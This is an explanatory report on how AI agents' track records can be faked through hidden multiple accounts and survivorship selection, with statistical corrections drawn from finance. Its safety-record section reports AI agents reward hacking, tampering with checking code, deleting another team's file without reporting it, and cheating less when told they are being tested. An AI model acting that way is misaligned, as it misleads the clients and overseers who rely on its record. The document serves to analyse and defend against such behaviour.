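# Survivorship and many-account attacks on trust in AI agents' track records

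## Track records, identities and the ways to fake a good history

An AI agent is a software system, usually a large language model with access to tools, that acts for someone. It may trade, write code, book travel or buy services from other software. The operator is the person or organisation that launches the agent and profits from it. Many agents work only inside one company, where the people who rely on an agent also control it. Others deal with strangers. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes agents that check in to flights and work through customer-service systems on the open web, with no list of approved parties. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which lets cardholders authorise an agent to complete a purchase, launched in Australia in January 2026.

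A relying party is a person, firm or agent that must decide, from a record, whether to trust an AI agent with money, data or a task. It usually cannot look inside the agent and has never dealt with it before, so it relies on past results, such as ratings from earlier clients, a payment history, contest scores or certificates from a testing body. Each of these is tied to an identity, meaning a name, account or cryptographic key that stays the same from one dealing to the next. The agent's track record is the set of results that a relying party can see under one identity. An operator can hold many identities, and a relying party cannot tell from a track record how many.

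### Proposals to trust agents by their records

Several groups want to make such records the main basis of trust between agents. A leading proposal from Google DeepMind, *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), separates reputation from trust. Reputation is the public, verifiable history of an agent's reliability. Trust is private, and each relying party sets its own threshold for it, so an agent with an excellent reputation may still fall short for a dangerous task.

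They describe three ways to record an agent's history. A tamper-proof ledger would log every finished task, including whether it succeeded, what it cost, whether it was on time and how the client rated its quality. Other agents or an industry body would issue signed credentials for particular skills, such as translating legal documents. Conduct scores would rate how clearly an agent explains its reasoning and how well it follows safety protocols.

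Tomašev and colleagues propose graduated authority, in which agents get more freedom as their reputation improves. Agents that have earned little trust work under mandatory oversight and caps on transaction value, while agents with a high reputation "operate with minimal intervention". For routine tasks whose effects someone can undo, a reputation score above a threshold could be enough for an agent to get standing permissions. But in hospitals or critical infrastructure, an agent would get access only for the task at hand and, where appropriate, only after a human or another third party approves. A sudden fall in an agent's score would cancel its permissions automatically.

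Other designs differ mainly in what they count. Chard (2026), in *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web*, presents Cairn, a platform where agents check the community's opinion of a tool or service before using it, then file a rating with evidence. Cairn gives old ratings less weight than new ones and discounts scores based on few observations. Chard tested it in simulations against raters who lie, collude or camouflage themselves. Researchers at Circle, a digital-payments company, instead rank providers by payment history. According to Cryptured's *Circle Anduin Research Tests Payment-Based Reputation* (2026), their experiment measures later purchases, not the quality or safety of the service, so a high rank is evidence of demand but only indirect evidence of good work. For agents that write and review software, *AgentReputation* (2026) proposes a three-layer framework and lists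 open problems that include how to treat newcomers and how to keep up with adversaries who adapt. ERC-8004, a standard for public registries of agents and client feedback, is already live, and *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examines its reliability.

Lopez (2026) argues in a Fortune opinion piece, *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*, that AI agents need a credit system because liability law works only where an agent has an owner to sue.

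Reid and colleagues advise almost the opposite. They write that an organisation in an open environment should assume that any counterparty may be hostile, however cooperative it looks at first, because evidence about behaviour builds up only over repeated dealings and an adversary can easily manipulate it. The disagreement is about how much a relying party may infer from a good record.

### Four premises

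Someone who reads a good record and extends trust on the strength of it relies on four premises:

- Ownership: the record belongs to this agent. The agent did the work, and real clients judged it.
- Completeness: the record leaves out nothing that would change the verdict.
- Skill: luck did not produce the results.
- Continuity: the agent will go on behaving the same way.

If all four hold, trust is reasonable. Each can fail while the others stand, and an attacker needs only one failure.

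Fabrication breaks ownership because the operator invents the record through fake ratings, transactions or endorsements. In a simple case from Reid and colleagues, a malicious agent registers four identities, A to D, and uses A, B and C to report good experiences with D. A relying party that looks up D finds what appear to be three satisfied clients, all run by D's controller. Identities that look independent but have a single controller are called Sybil accounts. The fraud works because the reputation system treats the number of endorsers as evidence, and it would fail if the system could trace the endorsements to their common source.

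Whitewashing makes a track record incomplete. An operator whose agent has cheated or failed drops the identity and starts again under a new one. The new record is accurate but short, like any honest beginner's. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025), which proposes software to track how reliable public figures' past statements have been, addresses a milder form of this problem, which is that people may delete statements that aged badly. It suggests keeping a count of who deletes things. That can work for a politician, who keeps the same name after the deletion, but not for an agent whose operator can delete the name as well.

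Continuity fails when an agent behaves well until the stakes are high. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, model this as a choice that recurs in every period. A better score and a longer history both raise *v*, the value of the business that clients entrust to the agent. An honest agent earns a fee *f* on each unit of that business and pays the cost *c* of doing good work, so its profit is *fv* − *c*. An agent that betrays its clients takes a larger share *θ* of the same business and then pays a cost *κ* to get going again, which yields *θv* − *κ*. (The full model adds a deposit that the cheat would lose.)

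Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent earns a 5% fee, can steal 50% of the business it handles, and must pay $2,000 to start afresh after a theft. Ignoring the cost of good work, an agent with $1,000 of business per period earns $50 by working honestly and loses $1,500 by stealing. With $100,000 of business, it earns $5,000 honestly or $48,000 by stealing. Stealing also means giving up future fees, but the agent would need almost ten periods of honest work to earn as much as one theft, so an operator who can rebuild a reputation faster than that comes out ahead. Because a good record brought in the $100,000, Gatta and colleagues argue that reputation increases how much an agent can steal as well as how much it would lose by cheating.

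An agent's past performance can also fail to predict its future performance without any betrayal. Tomašev and colleagues point out that an agent can inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. Its record is then genuine, complete and not due to luck, but it is poor evidence of how the agent would do on a hard task.

A good record can come from luck rather than skill, even when nobody cheats. In an article in the Mail & Guardian, the mathematician John Allen Paulos imagines a thousand investors, half of whom beat the share index each year by chance. After ten years, about one of them has beaten it every time and appears on the cover of Fortune as a master stock-picker. Anyone who knows about the other 999 can discount the feat. Survivorship bias is the error of judging a group by the members still visible after the failures have gone. In a survivorship attack, an operator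 causes this error on purpose by running many agents or accounts and showing only those with good records.

### The stock-tip fraud

The attack follows the pattern of an older, well-known scam. A swindler writes to 1,024 people about a share, telling half of them that it will go up in the coming week and half that it will go down. Whatever the share does, 512 people have received a correct tip. The swindler then writes only to those 512, splitting the predictions the same way. After two weeks 256 people have seen two correct tips, after five weeks 32 people have seen five, and after ten weeks one person has seen ten in a row. The swindler sends 2,046 letters in total and needs no knowledge of the market.

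The last recipient may reason that a guesser would get ten tips right only once in 1,024 tries. That is correct for a guesser chosen in advance. But the swindler was certain to end up with a recipient who had seen ten correct tips, and the only uncertainty was who it would be.

The tale is probably a parable. In *Betting On Math*, an extract from the book *How Not to Be Wrong*, the mathematician Ellenberg reports often hearing it told as true but finding no evidence that it ever happened. The closest case Ellenberg found was a 2008 television show in which the magician Derren Brown did something similar with horse races and thousands of Britons, then revealed the trick. Van Maanen, in *Letters from a clairvoyant* (2015), traces the plot to a 1954 short story in the Canadian magazine Maclean's and a 1957 Hitchcock television episode. Paulos later added numbers in the book *Innumeracy*: 32,000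 letters, 500 people left after six correct tips, and a price of $500 each for the seventh.

In the Hitchcock version, the swindler sends one last arbitrary tip to the 125 people who have paid. The hero stakes $15,000 from the company safe on it, wins, and walks off convinced. A sceptical colleague later goes looking for the swindler and learns from a postal inspector how the scheme worked. The final win adds little to the credibility of the swindler's record, because 125 people received the tip and the story follows a winner.

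Ellenberg's diagnosis is that the con gives the victim only true information, which invites a wrong conclusion. This separates a survivorship attack from fabrication. Suppose an operator launches 1,024 trading agents and assigns each one a different possible sequence of ten up-or-down bets. After ten rounds, one agent has won all ten bets. The operator shuts down the other 1,023 and offers the winner's services to the public. An auditor who checks the winner's ten trades will find real orders, at real prices, with strangers on the other side, whereas the same audit might well expose D and its three invented clients.

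A tamper-proof ledger does not help much here either. It preserves the ten wins, and it may preserve the losing agents' trades too, but under 1,023 other identities that nobody has connected with the winner. A relying party can therefore see the winning identity's complete record without knowing how many agents the operator ran, which determines whether ten wins are impressive. When that number is unknown, the relying party can use probability to work out how far to discount the record.

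The agent version can deceive more people than the original. The letter-writer needs each victim to see only their own letters, and ends up with one believer for every 1,024 people approached. An agent's track record is public, so the operator can show the one surviving agent to every relying party in the market.

### Why extra accounts are hard to rule out

Fabrication and survivorship attacks both depend on one party holding several identities, so the obvious defence is to allow each party only one. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) showed how difficult this is when no trusted authority issues identities. The paper studied peer-to-peer networks, in which computers that know nothing of one another share work. It distinguished an entity, the actual machine or its controller, from an identity, the persistent name under which the entity sends messages. A participant sees only identities. Without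 an authority, it can either test newcomers itself or accept those whom others vouch for.

A direct test has to demand something that one entity could not do under two names, such as solving two hard puzzles at once. But the weakest honest participant must be able to pass, so an attacker with ρ times that participant's resources can pass ρ times and hold ρ identities. This limit holds only if everybody takes the test at the same moment. Otherwise the attacker can solve the puzzles one after another on the same computer and gain identities without limit.

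Requiring *q* accepted identities to vouch for each newcomer is no safer. An attacker who gets *q* identities of its own accepted can then vouch for as many more as it likes. And if the honest participants run their tests at different times, even an attacker with minimal resources can present a different identity to each group of *q* testers. With 1,000 honest participants and ten required to vouch for each newcomer, one weak machine can present 100 identities.

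To exclude Sybil accounts, all participants would need nearly equal resources, everyone would have to test all identities simultaneously, and the system would have to require more vouchers for each identity than it has faulty participants. Douceur called these conditions "neither justifiable as assumptions nor practically realizable as system requirements".

The theorem leaves two options. An authority can certify identities, and Douceur observed that many systems already rely on one implicitly, for instance when they identify machines by internet addresses that a central body allocates. Or a system can make identities hard to obtain, which limits how many an attacker can hold but doesn't limit the attacker to one. Survivorship attacks raise a further problem beyond the one Douceur studied, because they don't require many identities at the same time. An operator limited to one agent at a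 time could still run it for ten rounds, discard it if it loses and start another. Preventing this requires that operators can't abandon their identities, as well as that separate identities belong to separate operators.

### What changes when the account-holder is software

People already use these attacks against other people, but agents make them cheaper and faster. To try out a thousand human traders, a firm must find and pay a thousand people. Their abilities will differ, so the best record among them is at least some evidence of skill. A thousand copies of one agent have the same ability, so any differences in their records come from chance or from the tasks they happened to get, and the best record is almost no evidence of how the chosen copy differs from the others. Ten weekly share tips take ten weeks, but an agent that does short jobs can build up a long history in far less time,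 and a thousand copies can do so in parallel.

Discarding the failures is also easier with agents. A professional who ruins a client keeps the same name and may face a lawsuit or expulsion from the trade. Gatta and colleagues contrast this with an agent under an identity that anyone can create without permission. They write that its controller can easily abandon and replace it, and that software can create, run and coordinate the replacements.

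Reid and colleagues report that Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had more than 1.5 million agents, but security researchers could establish only about 17,000 human principals behind them, or close to 90 agents per person. A person may run 90 agents openly and for harmless reasons, so these figures don't measure the number of attacks. But a relying party who sees 90 agents agree on such a network may be hearing from one person.

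## How much a good record proves when the number of attempts is hidden

Suppose a trading agent has correctly called ten share-price moves in a row, up or down, and its operator may have run any number of other agents. An agent that merely guesses gets one call right with probability 1/2 and *k* calls in a row with probability 2⁻ᵏ, so it slips at least once with probability 1 − 2⁻ᵏ. If *N* agents guess independently, they all slip with probability (1 − 2⁻ᵏ)ᴺ. The probability that at least one of them finishes with a perfect record is therefore

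1 − (1 − 2⁻ᵏ)ᴺ.

For ten calls, this comes to about 0.1% with one guesser, 9% with 100 and 63% with 1,024.

The swindler's 1,024 letters are certain to include a perfect record because they cover every possible sequence, whereas 1,024 independent random guessers would produce one 63% of the time. Using different sequences helps a little even when there are too few accounts to cover them all. With 512 agents, the chance of at least one perfect record is 50% if each uses a different sequence and 39% if they guess at random.

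The formula works for any test if we replace 2⁻ᵏ with the false-pass rate α, the probability that an unfit agent passes. *Statistical Overfitting and Backtest Performance* (Bailey, Ger and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of ten dice all landing on six, which happens about once in 60 million rolls. A computer can try 60 million variations of an investment strategy in a few minutes. With that many tries, the chance of at least one success is again 63%, as it is whenever *N* is large and equals 1/α.

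### How long a record has to be

The chance that at least one of *N* guessing agents gets *k* yes-or-no calls all right is close to *N* × 2⁻ᵏ when that chance is small. Keeping it under 1% takes about log₂(100*N*) calls, which is 17 for a thousand agents and 27 for a million. Each further call doubles the number of agents an attacker needs, while an honest agent only has to make one more call. But the attacker can drop each agent at its first wrong call, which removes half of them after the first round. Covering all 131,072 sequences of 17 calls therefore takes about 262,000 calls, or an average of two per agent. Whether that is worth doing depends on the cost of entering each agent.

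Requiring a perfect record also excludes nearly everyone with real skill. A forecaster who is right 60% of the time would be valuable in many markets, but would get 17 calls in a row right only once in about 5,900 attempts. If one such forecaster competes with a thousand guessers, a perfect record is about 45 times as likely to come from a guesser as from the forecaster.

A more realistic test allows mistakes but requires a good score over many calls. The table gives the record length each kind of test needs to keep the chance that any guesser passes at or below 1%. The lengths in the last column, calculated with the normal approximation, are also long enough for a forecaster who is right 60% of the time to pass four times out of five.

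| Agents tried | Calls, if the record must be perfect | Calls, to recognise a 60% forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | about 250 |
| 10 | 10 | about 380 |
| 100 | 14 | about 520 |
| 1,000 | 17 | about 650 |
| 1,000,000 | 27 | about 1,040 |

Going from one attempt to a million multiplies the necessary length of the record by about four, so a long record can withstand a great deal of hidden selection. A relying party that cannot find out *N* can still work out how large it would have to be to explain the record. By the 1% standard, ten perfect calls stop being convincing at about ten attempts, while twenty-seven remain convincing until there are more than a million.

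These lengths apply to a record that already existed when the relying party saw it. If the relying party picks one agent and then sets it new calls, the top row applies, because the operator can't choose among agents after seeing the results. A single guesser is about as likely to get seven new calls right as the best of a thousand guessers is to get 17 right. This test protects less when many clients use it. An operator who sends 125 lucky survivors to 125 clients, like the swindler in the Hitchcock story, can expect about one survivor to get seven new calls right, and its client will then trust it even more.

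### Scores with noise in them

Most records are scores, such as an average rating or a trading return. Suppose all agents have the same ability and their scores differ only through normally distributed noise. On average, the best of ten scores will be 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 will be 2.5 above it, the best of 1,000 about 3.2 and the best of a million about 4.9. A single agent chosen in advance would score 3.2 standard deviations above the mean less than once in a thousand tries, so the best of 1,000 agents looks exceptional by any ordinary statistical test.

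Finance has studied this problem closely because traders can easily try out strategies on old price data, a practice called backtesting. They usually compare strategies by the Sharpe ratio, the average return above that of a risk-free investment divided by the standard deviation of the returns. According to Bailey and colleagues, someone who tries 45 independent variations of a worthless strategy on five years of daily data will probably find one with a Sharpe ratio of about 1. The best of 45 noisy scores lies about 2.24 standard deviations above the mean, and over five years the noise in an annual Sharpe ratio has a standard deviation of about 1/√5, or 0.45, so the best ratio would be about 2.24 × 0.45, or 1.0.

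They also built a program to demonstrate the effect. It generates random prices, on which no strategy can have an edge, and tries every combination of entry day, holding period, loss limit and direction of the bet. It then applies the combination with the best Sharpe ratio to a second set of random prices. Over 400 runs, the chosen strategies had Sharpe ratios centred on 0.9 with the first set of prices and on zero with the second. In one run the ratio fell from 1.59 to −0.18.

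Bailey and Lopez de Prado proposed a correction in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (2014). It compares the observed ratio with the best that luck would be expected to produce, instead of with zero. For *N* independent trials, that benchmark is

SR₀ = √V × [(1 − γ) Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(N*e*))].

Here V is the variance of the Sharpe ratios across all the trials, γ is about 0.577, *e* is about 2.718, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. The expression in square brackets approximates the expected best of *N* noisy scores. For *N* = 1,000 it gives 3.26, while the exact value is 3.24. *Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (2018), a code implementation, plots the benchmark for different values of V and shows that it rises with both the spread and the number of trials.

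The deflated Sharpe ratio is then

DSR = Φ[(SR − SR₀) × √(T − 1) / √(1 − *s* SR + (*h* − 1) SR²/4)],

where SR is the observed ratio per period, T the number of returns, *s* their skewness and *h* their kurtosis, a measure of how often extreme returns occur. The last two terms matter for strategies that make small, steady gains and occasionally lose a fortune, since an ordinary Sharpe ratio flatters them. The result is the probability that a strategy whose true ratio was only SR₀ would have done worse than the one on show. A value above 95% is the usual standard for ruling out luck.

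Most investors would consider an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.5 over five years of daily trading excellent. If an agent with this record and normally distributed returns was the only one its operator ran, the benchmark is zero and the deflated Sharpe ratio (DSR) is 99.96%. If the operator also ran other agents that differed only by noise, the DSR falls to 87% with 45 attempts in total, 54% with 1,000 and 7% with a million. It drops below 95% at the fourteenth attempt, so 13 discarded agents are enough to put the record in doubt.

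The correction needs *N* and V, and an operator who hides the failures hides both. Even without an attacker, the figures are hard to get. *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (2014) observes that analysts and academics rarely report how many configurations they tried, so investors cannot judge how far the search inflated the result. Harvey (2013) developed a method for calculating the right "haircut", or reduction, for any reported Sharpe ratio when researchers have run multiple tests. Bailey and colleagues conclude that no threshold or haircut is safe. Both can be right, because a haircut can correct for a known number of tests, but no fixed haircut is large enough for a searcher who can always run more.

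According to Bailey and colleagues, holding back some data for a final check doesn't solve the problem either, because someone who tries enough strategies will find one that does well on both parts. Similarly, if an operator chose an agent after seeing its results in two marketplaces, the second set of results lengthens the record but doesn't independently check the first.

### From a pass to the chance that an agent is fit

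The calculations so far give the probability that luck would produce a good record. A relying party wants to know how likely an agent with a good record is to be fit for the job, which also depends on how many fit and unfit agents there are.

Suppose 100 agents take a test and 20 of them are fit. A fit agent passes with probability β = 0.8 (the true-pass rate), and an unfit one with probability α = 0.01. On average, 16 fit agents and 0.8 unfit agents pass, so fit agents account for 16 out of 16.8 passes, or 95%. Now an operator adds 10,000 unfit agents. The test is as strict as before, but about 101 unfit agents now pass it, and fit agents' share of passes falls to 16 out of 116.8, or 14%.

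Bayes' rule puts this in general form. If π is the share of entrants that are fit, also called the base rate, then

P(fit, given a pass) = πβ / [πβ + (1 − π)α].

Working with odds is often easier. Before the test, the odds that an entrant is fit are 20 to 80, or 1 to 4. A pass multiplies them by β/α, which is 80, and gives 20 to 1. After the flood, the starting odds are 20 to 10,080, and multiplying by 80 gives about 1 to 6. A pass is as strong evidence as it was before the flood, but the starting odds are much lower.

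The extra entrants also harm honest operators. Their 16 fit agents hold the same certificates as before, but a client who knows about the extra entrants has reason to doubt every certificate. To bring the share of certified agents that are fit back to 95%, the tester would have to cut α, the chance that an unfit agent passes, from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 12,600 without failing more of the fit agents. If the test uses yes/no calls and requires a perfect score, it would need 14 calls instead of 7. Letting unfit agents retake the test causes the same kind of harm as adding more of them.

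A relying party can detect the flood without knowing who owns which agent, if failures stay visible. The pass rate falls from 16.8% before the flood to about 1.16% after it, barely above the 1% expected if every entrant were unfit. The share of fit entrants is (pass rate − α)/(β − α), where α and β are the pass rates of unfit and fit agents. This gives about 0.2%, which matches the 20 fit agents out of 10,100. A registry that knows its test's error rates and publishes the number of entrants, including those that have since closed, therefore gives clients what they need to work out the base rate. If the registry lists only the agents that passed, clients see 117 certificates and cannot tell whether 200 agents or 10,000 tried for them.

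### When hidden siblings matter

How much hidden attempts weaken a record depends on whether the hidden agents' results carry any information about the agent whose record is shown. Hidden attempts therefore don't always make a record mean less, although the examples of dice and stock tips suggest that they do.

Suppose an operator launches 1,000 agents of different designs, each with a 20% chance of being fit, regardless of the others. With the same test as before, about 160 of the 200 fit agents pass, and so do 8 of the 800 unfit ones. The operator shows a client one of the passing agents and hides the rest. The chance that this agent is fit is 160/168, or 95%, the same as if the operator had launched only one agent and it had passed. The extra launches only made it almost certain that the operator would have a passing agent to show.

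In this case the hidden siblings can mislead a client only about the base rate. If a client believes that 20% of entrants are fit, but the operator has filled the pool with unfit ones, the client will trust a pass far too much. In the stock-tip fraud the base rate is zero, because no letter comes from anyone who can predict the market. The victim mistakenly thinks the writer might be one of the rare people who can, and knowing about the other letters would correct that mistake.

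This result differs from the deflated Sharpe ratio, in which *N* matters a great deal, because it assumes that the relying party already knows how much agents' true ability varies. Suppose that noise in agents' scores has a standard deviation of 1 and true ability has a standard deviation of 0.2. The best estimate of an agent's true lead over the average is then about 4% of its observed lead, because 0.2²/(0.2² + 1²) ≈ 0.04. An agent that scores 3.2 above the average is probably about 0.12 better than average, whether it was the only agent or the best of a thousand. If ability varied as much as the noise, the estimate would be half the observed lead, or 1.6, and again *N* would make no difference. But a relying party seldom knows how much ability varies, and has to estimate it from the records it can see, which are the ones that operators chose to keep.

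If the agents are instead copies of one system, they are all fit or all unfit, so a hidden copy's failure is direct evidence about the copy the client sees. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the system is fit, and that each copy takes the same test with independent luck. One pass raises the chance to 95%. If the client learns that another copy failed, it drops to 80%. A second failure lowers it to 45%, and a third lowers it to 14%, the same reduction that 10,000 unfit, unrelated agents would cause.

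If a client knows how many copies the operator ran but not how many passed, the only evidence is that at least one did. A fit system will nearly always produce at least one pass, but so will an unfit one if the operator runs enough copies. The table compares the chance that the agent the operator presents is fit in the two situations.

| Agents the operator ran | If their skills are independent | If they are copies of one system |
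|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% |
| 10 | 95% | 72% |
| 100 | 95% | 28% |
| 1,000 | 95% | 20% |

With a thousand copies, the figure is back at the 20% the client assumed before seeing any record, because the operator could have shown a pass whether or not the system was good.

Most fleets of agents probably fall between these cases. Two agents may run on the same underlying model with different instructions or tools, so one's failure is some evidence about the other, but not conclusive. In a simple model of this, each sibling has a probability *c* of sharing the shown agent's fitness, and otherwise has the usual 20% chance of being fit. When *c* is one half, one failed sibling lowers the chance that the shown agent is fit from 95% to 92%, five lower it to 54%, and ten lower it to 6%. Even when *c* is only a tenth, 50 failures lower it to 13%, so hidden failures can matter even when agents are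 weakly linked, if an operator can discard them by the dozen.

Copies of an agent may share their luck as well as their ability, which works against the attacker. A thousand trading agents that all buy the same share will win or lose together, so the operator gets only one real attempt. If every pair of scores has a correlation of ρ, the best score's expected lead over the average shrinks by a factor of √(1 − ρ). At a correlation of 0.5, the best of a thousand does about as well as the best of 55 independent scores, and at 0.9, about as well as the best of four. But an operator can avoid this by telling the copies to make different bets, as the swindler did. The most useful fleet for a survivorship attack therefore consists of agents that have the same ability but make different bets.

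A relying party should therefore ask about other agents built on the same system before asking about anything else the operator has run. If the operator ran the same design 50 times and 49 of those runs are missing from the record, the relying party has reason to discount the survivor heavily. A firm that tried 50 unrelated designs and offers the best one may be doing ordinary product development.

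### Why clean safety records are weak evidence

An agent that might cheat or cause damage can get a good record by luck more easily than a trading agent can. A lucky trading record requires unusual success, but the other agent's record only has to be free of cheating and damage, and most runs of a fairly unreliable agent go well.

The AI security company Gray Swan runs the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that went online in December 2026. It includes a benchmark for reward hacking, in which an agent exploits a flaw in the scoring or takes a forbidden shortcut instead of doing the task properly. The benchmark reports the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one case in which an agent had to free up space in a shared store of files. The agent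 deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%. Faisal gives 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

If a model cheats in 4.1% of runs, and we assume for now that the runs are independent, one copy has a 12% chance (0.959⁵⁰) of completing 50 runs without cheating. If an operator runs 20 copies, the probability that at least one has a clean record is 1 − (1 − 0.959⁵⁰)²⁰, or 93%. The operator can present that copy as an agent with 50 jobs and no incidents, even though it is the same model as the other 19 and will still cheat in about one run in 24.

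A model with a 50.9% rate has less than a one in a quadrillion chance of 50 clean runs, so no plausible number of copies would produce a clean record. A survivorship attack on a safety record therefore works best for agents that are fairly safe, but not safe enough for the job. Longer records also make the attack harder. A model with a 4.1% rate would need about 66 copies to get, on average, one clean record of 100 runs, and about 280,000 copies to get one of 300 runs.

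These results depend heavily on the cheating rate, which tests measure only roughly. For Opus 5.5, Faisal reports an interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. At 1.2%, a single copy has a 55% chance of 50 clean runs, and an operator with 20 copies is practically certain to have at least one copy with that record. At 7.8%, those chances fall to about 2% for a single copy and 29% for the operator.

When the cheating rate is unknown, statisticians can bound it with the rule of three. If *n* independent runs contain no incident, the true rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. This bound is the rate *p* at which a clean record would occur only 5% of the time. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*. So 50 clean runs show only that the rate is probably below 6%, and a client who needs the same confidence that it is below 0.1% has to see about 3,000 clean runs.

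The rule of three assumes that nobody picked the record for being clean. If the record is the best of *N* copies, the 5% chance of error has to cover all of them, and the bound becomes roughly (3 + ln *N*)/*n*. That is about 6/*n* for 20 copies and 10/*n* for 1,000. After 50 clean runs by the best of 20 copies, the client can rule out only failure rates above about 12%.

The client would learn much more if the operator disclosed the records of all 20 copies, including the ones it threw away. Together the copies have made 1,000 runs, and a model that cheats in 4.1% of runs would cheat about 41 times. That is enough to estimate the rate to within about 1.2 percentage points.

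Assuming that tasks are independent can make a clean record look more reassuring than it should, since an agent may cheat on one kind of task and never on another. Imagine a model that always cheats on one of 25 kinds of task and never on the other 24. Its average rate is 4%, close to the figure in the example. An operator who gives it only the other 24 kinds will get a spotless record of any length from a single copy, but any client who brings the remaining kind will be cheated every time. Looking for hidden copies won't reveal the problem, because there are none, and the rule of three is misleading here because it applies only to tasks like those already in the record.

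Real models show some of this pattern. In the LessWrong post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 almost never cheated in most environments of a benchmark still under development. Two environments accounted for most of the cheating, and the average rate was about 10%. Opus 5.5 cheated about three times as often on the same benchmark, but Gray Swan found equal rates for the two models. A cheating rate evidently depends as much on the choice of tasks as on the agent.

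Task difficulty also affects how often agents cheat. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, tested 13 frontier models on multi-step tasks that offered shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step or tampering with the code that checks the answer. Models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more often on harder versions. Simple changes that closed off the shortcuts reduced cheating by 5.7 percentage points, a relative drop of 88%, without lowering the success rate. So an agent can earn a clean record where cheating is difficult and then cheat for a client whose systems are less secure.

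Some agents also behave differently when they know they are in a test. In an environment designed to tempt the model, peralice added one line to the instructions, stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. If the rates are right, though, Fable 5.2 has a 48% chance of ten clean runs with the line and less than a 2% chance without it. A record from labelled tests would then be weak evidence about unlabelled work, however many runs it contained.

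A clean record shows only that nobody noticed any cheating. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, used an automated monitor to look for cheating in its own evaluations and treats the rates it found as lower bounds, because the monitor may miss some cases. If a monitor catches half of all incidents, a model that cheats in 4.1% of runs has a 35% chance of an apparently clean record after 50 runs, compared with 12% if the monitor catches every incident. Under the rule of three, supporting the same conclusion then takes twice as many runs.

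## Hidden attempts in mutual funds and AI leaderboards

The stock-tip swindler is probably fictional, but investment firms have sold real funds using track records they picked in much the same way. AI companies have likewise entered models in a public ranking after testing dozens of models without disclosing them. Finance researchers have had decades to find the failures, so they have best measured how hidden attempts distort a record and which corrections work.

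### Funds that closed in public

A mutual fund pools savers' money and invests it, and its past returns serve as its track record. Most funds belong to a fund family, a company that runs several funds and charges each a percentage of its assets. Families close funds that do badly or merge them into better ones. If a database drops those funds, anyone who uses it to judge the industry averages only the returns of the funds that survived. This can happen without anyone intending it, because people who use a database to choose a fund have little need to see funds they can no longer buy.

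The asset manager Dimensional estimated survivorship bias in actively managed US share funds from 1991 to 2020. Its *Why Worry About Survivorship Bias?* compares funds by alpha, the part of a return that a fund's exposure to market risk does not explain. The median alpha was −0.84% a year for surviving funds and −1.44% for all funds, including defunct ones. Leaving out the defunct funds therefore makes the typical fund look 0.6 percentage points a year better than it was.

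Survivorship bias grows with the length of the sample. *Mutual Fund Survivorship* (2002) estimates it at 0.07% a year in one-year samples and 1% a year in samples longer than 15 years. Fund families tend to judge a fund on several years of results, so few funds disappear after one bad year, but a long sample is missing most of the funds that did badly for several years. To measure the bias, a researcher has to follow every fund that existed on some starting date and, when one merges into another, work out what its investors received.

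Missing funds can also make luck look like lasting skill. Brown and colleagues showed in *Survivorship Bias in Performance Studies* (1992) that this happens when some funds take more risk than others. Suppose that no manager has any skill. Each year, 400 cautious funds finish 1 percentage point above or below the market with equal probability, and 400 bold funds finish 10 points above or below it. Any fund that finishes 10 points below the market in a year closes, and the database deletes it. After two years, all the cautious funds remain, along with the 100 bold funds that beat the market both years.

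An analyst now looks up the second-year results of the first year's winners. The analyst finds 200 cautious funds, which on average matched the market, and 100 bold ones, which beat it by 10 points. Together these funds beat the market by an average of 3.3 points, while the first year's losers only matched it, so winners seem to keep winning even though every result was a coin toss.

*Mutual Fund Survivorship* reports that in real fund data, leaving out dead funds instead weakens the evidence that performance persists. This makes sense if fund families judge funds over several years, because a fund with a bad first year then survives only if its second year is good, so the surviving losers appear to recover. The same omission can therefore make past results look like a better or a worse guide to the future, depending on when the failures drop out. An outsider who doesn't know the rule for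 closing funds cannot tell in which direction to correct the results.

A complete database does not fully solve the problem. An earlier paper also called *Mutual Fund Survivorship* (Carhart, 1997) distinguishes survivor bias, which comes from sampling only funds that still exist at the end, from look-ahead bias, which comes from requiring funds to last for some time after the analyst ranks them. A client who checks how last year's top-rated agents did this year, but can score only those still running, introduces look-ahead bias even if the registry has kept every old rating.

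### Incubation

Fund families can also create survivorship bias on purpose. In incubation, a family starts several small funds with its own money and runs them privately, sometimes for years. It then opens some to the public and closes the rest. The records of the opened funds are genuine but include nothing about the closed ones.

Richard Evans came across fund incubation as a doctoral student, according to the Darden School of Business, where Evans now teaches. Evans noticed that some funds had very high returns but did not accept investors' money, phoned one of the companies to ask why, and was told that the funds were incubating.

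Finding the failures was harder, because closed incubator funds seldom appeared in the commercial databases. Evans (2009), in *Does Alpha Really Matter?*, first looked for funds that had been added to two databases, CRSP and Morningstar, some time after they began, with their earlier returns filled in afterwards. If the fund family had owned more than 25% of such a fund between its start and its entry into the databases, Evans classed it as incubated. Putnam Investments, for example, owned all of its Research Fund in August 1995 and remained a principal shareholder until 1998. Evans then searched the same families' filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) for funds that had closed while the family or the manager was still a principal shareholder. These were the failed incubator funds, and the filings still contained their returns.

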